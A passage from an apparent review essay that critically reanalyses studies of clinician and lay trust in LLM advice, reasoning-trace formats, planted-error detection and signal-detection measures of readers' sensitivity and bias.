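The formula comes from the variance of one person's average rating. If the ratings were independent, this variance would be σ²/m, where σ² is the variance of a single rating. Correlation between the ratings multiplies it by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which is the design effect. Dividing the number of ratings by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

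If, for example, the correlation between ratings from the same clinician is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 20 × 0.3 = 7. The 7,476 ratings are then equivalent to about 1,070 independent ones, or three per clinician, and confidence intervals should be about 2.6 times (the square root of 7) as wide as those calculated without accounting for the correlation. Recruiting twice as many clinicians would double the effective sample, while asking each clinician for 42 ratings instead of 21 would only raise the effective number per clinician from 3.0 to 3.2.

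This correction applies to an overall average or a between-subjects comparison. In a within-subjects design, a clinician's general scepticism largely cancels out.

The main result would hold even under very pessimistic assumptions. If each clinician's 21 ratings carried only as much information as one rating, and the researchers had divided the clinicians among five versions with about 71 in each group, the 95% interval around 0.94 would still run from about 0.6 to 1.3. But an effect of 0.25 would have an interval from about −0.1 to 0.6, which includes zero, so the evidence for the weakest forms of transparency depends much more on the design and on how the analysis handles repeated ratings.

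Ratings of the same patient case are also similar because all the clinicians are reacting to the same text. If the aim is to predict how clinicians will react to new cases, recruiting hundreds of clinicians does not make up for using only a small number of cases.

### More trust or more credulity?

The trial's abstract gives results only for trust, not for how many recommendations were correct or how often clinicians opened the links. Without knowing how many recommendations were correct, we cannot tell whether fact-checking made clinicians better judges of the advice or just more willing to accept it.

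If clinicians see only correct recommendations, their trust ratings can't show whether they checked the advice. One group might read the linked guidelines and trust the advice because it matches them, while another might see a tidy list of claims with links and trust it without reading further. Trust could rise from 27% to 67% in both groups, and no statistical analysis of the ratings could tell them apart. Including wrong recommendations would distinguish the groups, because trust would still rise in the second and probably fall in the first. A trial described in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* used such a design, giving some physicians advice with deliberate errors.

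Earlier research gives some reason to expect clinicians to be too trusting. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026), a review of 45 studies, found that explanations can increase trust but may also lead clinicians to trust incorrect recommendations too much. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that almost all types of explanation change how much weight clinicians give a model's advice but don't necessarily help them tell correct advice from incorrect.

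The best reply is that fact-checking gives clinicians an outside standard to check against, which most explanations, such as a model's own reasoning, don't. An oncologist who opens a link and finds an unrelated paragraph learns something about the system, even if she doesn't know the right treatment.

We think this reply is correct, but it depends on someone opening the links. At 30 seconds each, checking seven claims would take three and a half minutes per recommendation. The median clinician on MedArena spent less than a minute on two whole answers, so we would be surprised if most participants in a trial checked every claim.

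Trusting a source without checking it can still be reasonable. Few readers of a medical textbook look up its references, but they know that an editor or another reader might. The references are a good sign because a careless author would struggle to produce them. Links from retrieval software are a weaker sign because the software can attach a passage to any claim, true or false.

Researchers could test how much the links' content matters by giving some clinicians the same list of claims with links to randomly chosen guideline passages. If trust rose almost as much as with the original links, the clinicians would be responding mainly to the presence of links. Researchers could also record which links clinicians opened and compare the ratings of those who checked with the ratings of those who didn't.

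### Source references in uro-oncology

Carl and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution*, asked thirty urologists to compare ChatGPT with UroBot, a chatbot that retrieves urology guidelines, cites them in its answers and shows previews of the source text. In each of ten rounds, the urologists assessed advice on a cancer case and then stated their preferences. The questions covered correctness as well as trust.

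| Urologists' assessment | UroBot | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation correct | 73% | 50% |
| Sources attributed | 74% | 30% |
| Sources verifiable | 84% | 35% |

The urologists also trusted UroBot more. The trial measured their judgments of correctness as well as trust, and they more often judged UroBot's advice to be correct. They also had good reason to prefer its references, since 28% of ChatGPT's citations were nonexistent or outdated, and 83% did not point to a specific section.

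But the trial cannot show how much of the extra trust came from the references, because UroBot also gave better advice. It had also been more accurate in an earlier test, *Superhuman performance on urology board questions using an explainable language model*, where it answered 88.4% of exam questions correctly, compared with 77.6% for GPT-4o, the model it was built on. To isolate the effect of the references, researchers would have to show urologists the same UroBot answers with and without references. It would also help to know how much the urologists trusted UroBot when they judged its advice incorrect.

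Carl and colleagues acknowledge that ten cases may not represent the whole field. If all 30 urologists judged all ten cases, and judgements of the same case had a correlation of 0.3, the design effect would be 1 + 29 × 0.3 = 9.7. The 300 judgements would then give about as much information about performance on new cases as 31 independent judgements.

### An agent that shows its searches

*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared three systems on 315 cases that included medical images: OpenAI's o3 with tools such as literature search and image analysis, o3 without tools, and GPT-4o. The cases came mostly from exams and textbooks and covered many specialties, not only cancer.

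One case shows why advice might deserve trust when a physician can see the search behind it. A young woman with poorly controlled asthma had a dangerously fast heartbeat. Without tools, o3 recommended adenosine, the standard first treatment. With tools, it also began with adenosine, but then searched the guidelines, found a warning about asthma and switched to verapamil, which was the reference answer. A physician could see that the warning prompted the change.

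Three physicians compared the reasoning of o3 with and without tools by answering the question "which model's professional competence am I willing to trust?" They preferred the version with tools in 84% of cases. They then ranked the final answers of both versions and GPT-4o by how willing they were to adopt them. The version with tools came first in 49% of cases, the version without tools in 32% and GPT-4o in 19%.

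Yan and colleagues call this ranking "behavioral trust", but the physicians did not treat anyone, so it measures a stated intention. They also describe the comparison of reasoning as double-blind. Although the systems' names were hidden, the searches were still visible, so a physician who expected tools to help could easily tell which version had used them.

The researchers measured accuracy by having another model, Gemini 3 Flash, check whether each answer contained the reference answer. o3 with tools was correct in only 34.9% of cases, even though the systems could name up to five possibilities. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

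| System | Correct answers ranked first | Wrong answers ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| o3 with tools | 105 of 110 (95%) | 49 of 205 (24%) |
| o3 without tools | 33 of 70 (47%) | 67 of 245 (27%) |

For the version with tools, the physicians' preferences closely followed accuracy, an encouraging result that recording trust alone would not have revealed. Some of their reasons also suggest that they read the evidence. In 15 of the 50 cases where they rejected this version's reasoning, their main reason was that it had misapplied a source.

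The 24% that the paper describes as over-reliance is hard to interpret because physicians had to rank one of the three answers first, even if all three were wrong and they would have rejected them all. The ranking also distorts the measure of the opposite error, distrust of correct answers. When both versions of o3 were right, only one could come first, so the other counted as distrusted. This probably explains much of the 47% in the second row.

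The same problem affects the paper's conclusion that tools reduce misplaced trust and distrust. The significant result (p < 0.001) combines the two errors. For over-reliance alone, the difference between 24% and 27% could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.4 by a rough calculation). Asking physicians to accept or reject each answer separately would have avoided both distortions.

Another weakness is that the study had only three physicians. The published 95% interval for the 84% preference, from 80% to 88%, was calculated as if the 315 judgements were independent. If each physician reviewed about 105 cases, a correlation of just 0.1 between judgements by the same physician would give a design effect of 11.4 and widen the interval from four percentage points on either side to about 14. Even that is a guess, because with so few physicians, one physician's preference for guideline citations could account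 for a large part of the result.

### When higher trust is an improvement

Developers have a reason to want more trust, because patients miss out on better treatment if clinicians ignore a system that is usually right. *Physicians' acceptance of large language model–based clinical decision support tools* surveyed doctors who treat gynaecological cancers. The doctors gave a median score of 6 to the idea that such systems could improve their decisions, but only 4 to their general trust in the recommendations.

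Whether an increase in trust helps patients depends on how often the advice is right and how much harm wrong advice does. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, 90 of them correct, and clinicians follow those they trust. If trust rises from 26.9% to 66.5% for correct and incorrect advice alike, clinicians follow about 36 more correct recommendations and four more incorrect ones. Patients benefit overall unless following a wrong recommendation does more than nine times as much harm as following a right one does good, which is possible in cancer treatment. If only half of the recommendations were correct, the increase would hurt patients overall whenever a wrong one did more harm than a right one did good.

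This calculation exaggerates both effects because it assumes that clinicians always act on their trust, whereas TAIGHA scores predicted behaviour only weakly. It still shows why trust is a poor target on its own. A different display that raised trust in correct advice by 20 percentage points and left trust in incorrect advice unchanged would be better for patients than the first system if one wrong treatment did more harm than five right ones did good. But it would seem about half as effective in a trial that measured only trust.

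## Readers compare reasoning formats and look for planted errors

Researchers can test whether readers check an explanation by planting an error in it and recording who notices. For *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) planted one error in each of 42 pieces of reasoning by GPT-5 and showed them to 50 students, mixed with correct ones. They conclude that people prefer reasoning with more visible structure but check simpler reasoning better, though the counts support only part of that conclusion.

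### One problem in six formats

The problems were school arithmetic, factual questions that combine several passages, and short logic or language puzzles. For example, Elsa has 5 apples, Anna has 2 more than Elsa, and the question is how many they have together. The six formats would look roughly like this:

- **Direct answer.** The model answers 12, with little or no working.
- **Step by step.** Anna has 5 + 2 = 7 apples, and 5 + 7 = 12.
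- **Self-consistency.** The model solves the problem five times and takes the most common answer. Readers see how far the solutions agreed.
- **Plan-and-solve.** The model first states a plan (find Anna's apples, then add Elsa's) and then carries it out.
- **Least-to-most.** The model asks itself a smaller question, "How many apples does Anna have?", and uses the answer, 7, in the next one.
- **Buffer of thoughts.** The model retrieves a general template for this type of problem and fills in the numbers.

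Lim and colleagues used only problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in all six formats, so no format could do well by being right more often. But each format came from a different prompt, and the texts differed in length, wording and detail. OpenAI withholds GPT-5's raw reasoning, so readers saw steps the model had written for its visible answer.

The researchers recruited the students through announcements in university classes. Each student worked on three problems of one type and saw every problem in all six formats, in random order. The first problem came with questions about the structure of the reasoning, the second contained the planted errors, and the third came with questions about trust.

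### Real errors and false alarms

Each planted error was either a wrong calculation or a premise that contradicted the problem or an earlier step. Readers could name the faulty step, answer "No error" or answer "I cannot determine".

Researchers need to measure both the share of planted errors that readers catch and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct traces that readers flag. Without the false-alarm rate, a reader who calls every trace wrong would seem to detect errors perfectly. Localisation is a stricter test because it checks whether readers picked the right step.

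| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms | Flawed traces flagged | Right step, if the reader picked one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-and-solve | 13 of 50 | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 (57.1%) |
| Step by step | 11 | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 (95.5%) |
| Least-to-most | 11 | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 (90.5%) |
| Buffer of thoughts | 7 | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 (52.2%) |
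| Direct answer | 3 | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 (60.0%) |
| Self-consistency | 0 | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 (73.2%) |

The other five students saw no difference between the formats. The counts for self-consistency are larger because each student judged three separate solutions.

Plan-and-solve was the most popular format, with 26% of the votes against 22% for step-by-step reasoning. The difference was two votes, so one student switching from plan-and-solve to step-by-step would have produced a tie.

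The gap of three false alarms could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.4 by a rough calculation). Lim and colleagues also counted "I cannot determine" as a false alarm, so some of these readers may only have been unsure. The difference is still not significant (p ≈ 0.2) when the three most structured formats combined (14 of 73) are compared with direct answers and step-by-step reasoning combined (5 of 50).

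The gap in locating the error is much harder to attribute to chance (p ≈ 0.004). The published percentages leave out readers who missed the error or could not say where it was. With them included, 12 of 24 readers found the right step in plan-and-solve and 21 of 24 in step-by-step reasoning, still a large difference (p ≈ 0.01).

However, the gap may come from the particular errors rather than the format. Only six plan-and-solve traces contained an error, with about four readers each, so two or three confusing traces could account for all nine wrong choices. Plan-and-solve can produce such traces because a mistake in the plan may reappear in the working. If the plan has Anna with 2 apples fewer than Elsa and the working then calculates 5 − 2 = 3, a reader could reasonably blame either step. Readers' classifications also suggest a problem, since none of the 12 who found the right step in plan-and-solve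 classified the error as the researchers had, compared with 10 of 21 for step-by-step reasoning. A larger study with dozens of errors per format could separate the effect of the format from that of the particular errors.

Readers noticed errors at similar rates in every format, flagging 92% to 96% of the flawed traces, with step-by-step reasoning lowest by a trivial margin. The design may have made the errors easier to notice, because readers saw six versions of the same problem and could see when one reached a different answer from the rest. The physician with the embolism patient can't make that comparison because there is no correct version to check against.

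### Did readers misjudge the formats?

The students' more specific answers suggest that they judged the formats fairly well, although Lim and colleagues stress that preference and performance diverged. Only six of the 50 named plan-and-solve as the easiest format for detecting errors, and only five as the easiest for locating them. Step-by-step reasoning was the most common choice for detecting errors (16 students), and least-to-most was the most common for locating them (13, followed by step-by-step reasoning with 10). Readers located the errors most reliably in these two formats.

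The mismatch is clearest in confidence. When asked which format made them feel most confident in deciding whether to trust the reasoning, 16 students chose plan-and-solve and four chose step-by-step reasoning. This gap supports the paper's warning about structured formats better than the two-vote difference in overall preference does.

### Which step matters most?

For the first problem, readers picked the step that mattered most for the answer. Lim and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines as

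α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ.

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if all raters agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would predict. It also allows for missing answers (Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori, 2024). Lim and colleagues needed this because each student saw only one type of problem.

Suppose three readers pick the most important step in two traces. For the first trace they pick steps 2, 2 and 3, and for the second they all pick step 4. Each trace has three pairs of readers, and two of the six pairs disagree, so Dₒ = 2/6 = 0.33. Pooling all six choices (2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 4) gives 15 possible pairs, of which 11 differ, so Dₑ = 11/15 = 0.73. Alpha is then 1 − 0.33/0.73 = 0.55.

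In the study, agreement on which step was most important, measured by alpha, was 0.11 for buffer of thoughts, 0.26 for plan-and-solve, 0.30 for step-by-step reasoning and 0.37 for self-consistency. These values are low, since researchers who classify texts usually want at least 0.67 and preferably 0.8. Agreement on which step introduced an important supporting fact ranged from 0.05 to 0.48.

Alpha can be low even when readers mostly choose the same step. If the three readers had picked steps 4, 4 and 3 for the first trace, they would have agreed as often as before. But only five of the 15 pooled pairs would differ, so Dₑ would also be 0.33 and alpha would be 0. By this measure, their agreement is no better than chance for people who usually pick step 4. This could have happened in the study, because the traces had only three to five steps on average and the last step is a natural choice for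 the one that leads to the answer.

The wording of the question probably also caused disagreement. Readers had to choose the step that "most directly leads to (or is most important to generate)" the answer. In the apple problem, adding 5 and 7 leads most directly to the answer, but working out that Anna has 7 is arguably more important. Two readers could understand the reasoning equally well and still choose different steps.

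Readers can agree closely on which steps influenced a model and still be wrong. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) deleted single sentences from the reasoning traces of two open models and checked whether each deletion changed a later sentence the model wrote. Eighty readers tried to pick which of four earlier sentences had this effect when removed. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Where at least half of the readers agreed, the most popular choice was right only about 40% of the time.

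The test is harsh. In the published example, the correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", and deleting it changes the model's next remark. A reader looking for facts that support the answer would sensibly ignore that sentence.

### Trust ratings need wrong answers

For the third problem, students used five-point scales to rate whether they would rely on the reasoning, whether they would verify it first, and how easy it was to understand. Step-by-step reasoning had the highest average ratings for reliance (4.04, compared with 3.88 for plan-and-solve) and ease of understanding (4.12, compared with 3.62).

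Lim and colleagues say these questions measure trust calibration, or whether people trust reasoning more when it deserves it. But they seem to have planted errors only in the second problem, so the trust ratings cover only correct reasoning and cannot show whether students would have trusted a flawed version less.

Lim and colleagues also warn that the preferred formats combine high trust with low willingness to verify. On the verification scale, 1 means "would definitely verify" and 5 means "would not verify". Plan-and-solve averaged 2.64 and step-by-step reasoning 2.44, so on average students leaned towards checking both. The difference of 0.20 is also small compared with the standard deviation of individual ratings, which was about 1.4 to 1.5.

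In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected trust ratings for correct and flawed reasoning. They showed each of 800 crowd workers a picture and a short description of a situation, with a model's moral judgement and the reasoning behind it. Workers reported whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement and trust.

| Reasoning | Workers who reported an error | Average trust (1 to 7) |
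|---|---|---|
| Correct | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Trust was therefore partly calibrated. It fell by about a point when the reasoning contained a contradiction or an invented detail, but by only 0.37 when a step was missing. Workers who missed an error gave an average trust rating of 3.12, almost as high as those who read correct reasoning, while workers who reported the error gave an average of 1.99. People who already distrust AI may be quicker to report errors, which could explain some of this difference.

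The result for missing steps also shows a limit of planting errors in specific places. The wrong calculations and false premises that Lim and colleagues planted were on the page, but readers can notice an omission only if they know what should be there. In medicine, the omission may be the dangerous error, as when advice on trastuzumab does not mention the patient's heart failure.

Park and colleagues also varied the tone. With confident wording, 40.5% of workers reported an error, compared with 47.0% for neutral wording, and average trust was 2.70 for both. They conclude that confident wording makes readers scrutinize the reasoning less. But the averages appear to include reasoning without errors, so part of the drop may be a reduction in false alarms.

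### Plain text and interactive displays

Step-by-step text did well in Lim and colleagues' study, but the study compared it only with five other kinds of text. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared plain text with interactive displays. They gave 125 undergraduates solutions to school arithmetic problems either as plain text or in one of three interactive formats: highlighted text that appeared one step at a time, simplified program code, or a graph with arrows between the quantities. Readers of plain text did worst, identifying the faulty step 66.1% of the time, compared with 85.2% for readers of the graph.

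All four formats used the same underlying steps, so this comparison controls for content better than the one by Lim and colleagues. But the interactive displays also summarised the problem and colour-coded its numbers, and these additions may have helped more than the graph did.

Zhou and colleagues' other main measure, the share of solutions that readers correctly judged right or wrong, is less informative. Each student saw nine flawed solutions and one correct one, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90%. The average was 73.5% with plain text and 85.6% with the graph. One correct solution per student is also too few to tell whether a format helps people spot errors or makes them more likely to reject any solution.

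The paper reports the same test result (H = 13.12, p = 0.004) for overall accuracy, localisation and response time, which is almost certainly a copying error. The separate comparisons with plain text have different statistics, and they support the differences in accuracy and localisation but not in response time.

### Reasoning rewritten for users

Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested model reasoning written for people to check. Each step stated its goal, premises and result, and users could click to see which earlier steps it depended on. If they found a mistake, they could write a correction at that step, and the model would redo the rest.

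The study recruited 122 people online but analysed only 80. It excluded people who failed attention checks and people who repeatedly copied text, which suggested that they were using outside tools. Of the 80, 37 saw the new format and 43 saw standard step-by-step reasoning. Everyone checked four solutions to arithmetic problems, two right and two wrong. The errors in the wrong solutions were the model's own, which makes them more realistic than planted errors but harder to match between the groups.

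| Measure | Rewritten for users | Standard reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (1 to 7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (1 to 7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 6.13 | 6.03 |
| Solutions judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| Wrong answers fixed after feedback | 36% | 60% |

People found the new format easier and more useful. Both differences were significant in Schröppel's one-sided tests, which can detect only an improvement, but the difference in usefulness would have p ≈ 0.09 in a two-sided test. The difference in trust was not significant.

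Performance did not improve either. Both measures were lower with the new format, though not significantly. The last row covers only people who spotted at least one wrong answer. This group included 24 of the 43 people who saw standard reasoning but only 13 of the 37 who saw the new format (p ≈ 0.07 by a rough calculation). The result is too uncertain to show that the rewriting did harm, but there is no sign that it helped. One likely reason is that the model's output was about three times as long as standard reasoning.

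Trust averaged more than 6 out of 7 in both groups, although half of the first answers people saw were wrong. These high scores are a stronger reason to be cautious about trust questionnaires than the lack of a difference between the formats, because people who miss the errors have no reason to give a lower score.

### Reasoning turned into a picture

Long reasoning traces are tiring to read, so *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) turns them into interactive diagrams. Gemini 2.5 Pro divides a trace from DeepSeek R1 into phases, such as defining the problem and checking the answer, and writes a short summary of each. Users see the phases as boxes or on a timeline, and can click through to the original text. Eighteen participants used both diagrams and the raw text, with a different problem for each format.

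Seventeen of the 18 participants preferred one of the diagrams to the raw text. The median ease rating was 6 out of 7 for the timeline, 5 for the boxes and 4 for the raw text. The boxes also significantly reduced perceived workload.

The performance results depend on the task. Participants described the model's strategy better with the diagrams (median score 1.5 out of 2) than with raw text (1.0). They also estimated much more accurately what share of the trace the model had spent checking its answer. But the diagrams displayed this share directly, and participants could paraphrase the description of the strategy in Gemini's summaries. These results show that people can use the diagrams, but are weak evidence that the diagrams help them understand the trace more deeply.

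The diagrams did not help participants judge whether the model's answer was correct. With raw text, 17 of 18 were right, compared with 17 for the boxes and 16 for the timeline. Felder and colleagues attribute this to easy problems. Nearly everyone succeeded with plain text, which left little room for improvement, so the study does not show whether the diagrams would help people find errors in harder reasoning.

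### From puzzles to patients

These experiments can show that a format may feel easier without helping people find errors, but they cannot show which of two displays a hospital should choose. The hospital should therefore test error-finding directly, even if its physicians clearly prefer one display.

Most of the puzzles contain everything a reader needs to check the reasoning. Anyone can check whether 5 + 7 is 12, but checking whether clear breath sounds make pneumonia less likely requires medical training, and checking whether the sounds are clear requires examining the patient. A physician may spot a false medical premise in any format, which would make the layout less important. Or she may recognise a familiar pattern, skip the steps and miss an error that a careful student would have found. Results from lay readers cannot show which is more common, and they are even weaker evidence about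 readers who cannot check an answer at all.

Errors were also far more common in the puzzles than they would be in a good clinical system. Suppose 5 of 100 answers are wrong and physicians perform exactly like the students. With plan-and-solve, they would flag nearly all 5 wrong answers but also about 18 correct ones, so only about one warning in five would be justified. With step-by-step reasoning, they would flag about 7 correct answers, and roughly two warnings in five would be justified. A difference of a few percentage points in the false-alarm rate could therefore matter a lot on a ward, but measuring a difference that small takes hundreds of judgements of correct reasoning, not 26. Physicians who rarely see an error may also stop looking for one.

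Expert readers can miss planted errors. Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) summarises a simulation in which 20 primary-care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of them with planted errors. For each error, 13 to 15 physicians failed to correct it adequately, and the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts unedited. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe. The study had no lay comparison group. The drafts also contained no reasoning to check, so the study does not show whether a better explanation would have helped.

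## Readers judge answers they cannot check

Unlike the students who checked puzzles for planted errors, people often ask a language model questions they can't work out themselves, and the explanation may then be their only basis for judging the answer.

### Ratings of raw reasoning traces

The obvious text to show someone who wants to know how a model reached its answer is the reasoning trace. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked 100 people to rate model reasoning about dates. A typical question listed the jobs someone had held and asked which of them overlapped with another. Everyone saw the same five questions, but each group of 25 saw a different kind of reasoning:

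- **Raw traces** from DeepSeek R1.
- **Summaries** of those traces by GPT-4o-mini.
- **Post-hoc explanations**, also by GPT-4o-mini.
- **Rule-built traces**, which a program assembled from a template. They name the time relation in the question and the fact that answers it.

For a question about a French politician, the raw trace is about 320 words long and includes a discussion of whether party membership counts as a position, while the rule-built trace is two sentences long. The table shows six of the study's ratings. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), a longer paper on the same study, gives the full set.

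| Rating (1 to 5) | Raw trace | Summary | Post-hoc | Rule-built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped me understand the model's conclusion | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| Could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| No major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Effort | 4.54 | 2.39 | 2.17 | 2.86 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

The raw traces scored worst on every question, but some of the published numbers look unreliable. They are labelled medians but are probably averages, because the median of whole-number answers is always a whole number or ends in .5. The difference in mental demand between raw traces and summaries was not significant (p = 0.055), which is hard to reconcile with a gap of 1.8 points between groups of 25. The differences in effort and frustration were significant, and people can be expected to prefer two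 sentences to 320 words.

Bhambri and colleagues used two of their statements to measure faithfulness, one about whether the reasoning had gaps and one about whether it matched the facts in the question. Readers can judge both from the text alone, so the ratings measure plausibility. The rule-built traces show this, because they scored highest for helping readers understand why the model reached its conclusion even though a program wrote them from the dataset's labels.

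Bhambri and colleagues trained four small open models on each kind of text, paired with correct answers, and three of the four became most accurate with the raw traces. The rule-built traces, which people liked best, did worse than the summaries and explanations. The researchers conclude that developers should use traces to improve models and write separate explanations for users. That advice is sensible, but the experiment doesn't show that hard-to-read text trains models better, because the raw traces were also much longer and discussed more of the facts.

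In the longer paper, Bhambri and colleagues also trained models on deliberately wrong traces that ended in the right answer. One small model then answered 63.9% of the date questions correctly, compared with 52.9% after training on correct traces. On questions from a search engine, it did worse after training on the wrong traces (20.3%, compared with 26.3%). Sound reasoning and a right answer did not reliably go together in these models, which matters to anyone who reads a trace to judge the answer.

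### Readers who can follow but not solve

People in the rating study could check each answer against the list of facts. Palod and colleagues, two of whom also worked on that study, wanted participants who couldn't check the answers, so they recruited high-school graduates. They showed them DeepSeek R1's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from JEE Advanced, a very difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges, and asked them to decide whether each answer was correct.

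The best feature of the design is its choice of school leavers as readers. They know the vocabulary and can follow many of the steps, but would rarely find the solution themselves. Readers who could solve the problems could ignore the explanations and compare the answers with their own, so the study would partly measure mathematical ability. Someone who has never seen an integral would find every explanation equally hard to follow. A physician reading advice from outside her specialty is in a similar position to the school leavers.

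Each participant judged the model's answers to eight problems, and four of those answers were wrong. A useful system would make far fewer errors, but if nearly every answer had been right, readers who accepted everything would have done well with any explanation. Four problems were the same for everyone, and the other four were drawn at random from a larger set. Participants received $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgement, which gave them some reason to read carefully.

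About 25 people took part in each of five conditions:

- **Answer only.**
- **Raw trace:** DeepSeek R1's full reasoning.
- **Summary:** GPT-4o-mini's rewrite of the trace, in under 250 words. This is closest to what the large American developers show.
- **One-sided explanation:** another model, DeepSeek V3, explained why the answer was correct. It had this instruction even when the answer was wrong.
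- **Two-sided explanation:** DeepSeek V3 gave reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might not, with up to 250 words for each.

In the published example, the model correctly evaluates an integral as π²/4 − 2. The arguments against this answer are that a sign error in one step would have produced π²/4 + 2. The model did not make that error, so the reader has to decide whether an objection is about a real mistake or only a possible one.

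### What false trust measures

Palod and colleagues' main measure is false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

false trust = wrong answers judged correct / all answers judged correct.

If a reader accepts 30 answers and 12 of them are wrong, her false trust is 40%. Because half of the answers in the study were wrong, a reader who accepted answers at random would have a false trust of about 50%.

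False trust was highest in the answer-only condition, at 47.3%, and lowest with two-sided explanations, at 40.9%. The other three conditions were between 41.9% and 43.9%. Palod and colleagues write in their introduction that traces and post-hoc explanations significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation, but their figures show the opposite. In a footnote, they attribute the high figure for answers alone to readers' limited knowledge, which left them unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. This is probably true, but it implies that the explanations helped. The differences are also small for a study of this size, with 95% intervals of 38% to 57% for answers alone and 32% to 50% for two-sided explanations.

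False trust has two weaknesses as a measure. It depends on how often the system is wrong. If only 5% of the answers had been wrong, the same readers would have had false trust of about 4% in every condition. It also falls when readers become more reluctant to accept any answer, even if they are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Sensitivity and response bias

Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, separates the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones from the tendency to accept answers in general. It assumes that each answer leaves the reader with an impression of how likely it is to be right, and that the reader accepts any answer whose impression is above some threshold. Right answers make a better impression on average, but the impressions made by right and wrong answers overlap a lot. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between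 the two average impressions, in standard deviations. Response bias, written c, describes where the reader sets the threshold.

If H is the share of right answers that readers accept and F is the share of wrong answers that they accept, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2,

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it. A d′ of 0 means that readers cannot tell right from wrong. A negative c means that they lean towards accepting.

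If one reader accepts 84% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, and another accepts 50% and 16%, both have a d′ of about 1, so they are equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. But if half of the answers are wrong, false trust (the share of accepted answers that are wrong) is 37% for the first reader and 24% for the second.

With two-sided explanations, readers accepted 67.7% of right answers and 46.9% of wrong ones. The z values are 0.46 and −0.08, so d′ is 0.54 and c is −0.19. The paper does not include a signal detection analysis, so we calculated the last two columns of the table from its published percentages.

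| Condition | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9% | about 53% | 47.3% | 0.19 | −0.18 |
| Raw trace | 76.0% | about 55% | 41.9% | 0.57 | −0.42 |
| Summary | 64.6% | about 52% | 43.6% | 0.32 | −0.21 |
| One-sided explanation | 75.0% | about 58% | 43.9% | 0.46 | −0.44 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | about 47% | 40.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

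The paper's tables disagree slightly, apparently because one of them leaves out a few participants. Another table lists 75.0% and 54.0% for raw traces, which still gives a sensitivity of about 0.57. With that table's figures, the sensitivity for answers alone falls to 0.16.

Readers of raw traces and readers of two-sided explanations therefore had almost the same sensitivity but differed in bias. Readers of raw traces accepted more of both the correct and the incorrect answers, as did readers of one-sided explanations. Palod and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations also increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers.

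All of these sensitivities are low. A reader with no bias would judge about 61% of answers correctly with a d′ of 0.57, and 54% with a d′ of 0.19. The estimates are also imprecise. Even if we treat each person's eight judgements as independent, the 95% interval around each estimate extends almost 0.4 in either direction. The data suggest that an explanation is better than none, but we can't use them to rank the four kinds of explanation.

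### Are two-sided explanations better?

Palod and colleagues report in their table that readers accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones with summaries (66.0% and 51.0%) than with answers alone (60.4% and 54.2%). Yet they argue that only the two-sided explanation had both effects, and conclude that it alone "genuinely improves" readers' ability to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

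The paper's remaining tests don't support the claim either. A regression that allows for differences between participants and problems compares every condition with two-sided explanations. Readers who saw only the answer had 28% lower odds of judging it correctly (odds ratio 0.72, p = 0.032), while readers who saw raw traces were practically as accurate as those who saw two-sided explanations (odds ratio 1.01, p = 0.933). The paper does not compare raw traces with answers alone, but dividing 1.01 by 0.72 gives an odds ratio of about 1.4, the same as for two-sided explanations. Any evidence that two-sided explanations improve judgement is therefore almost equally good evidence that raw traces do.

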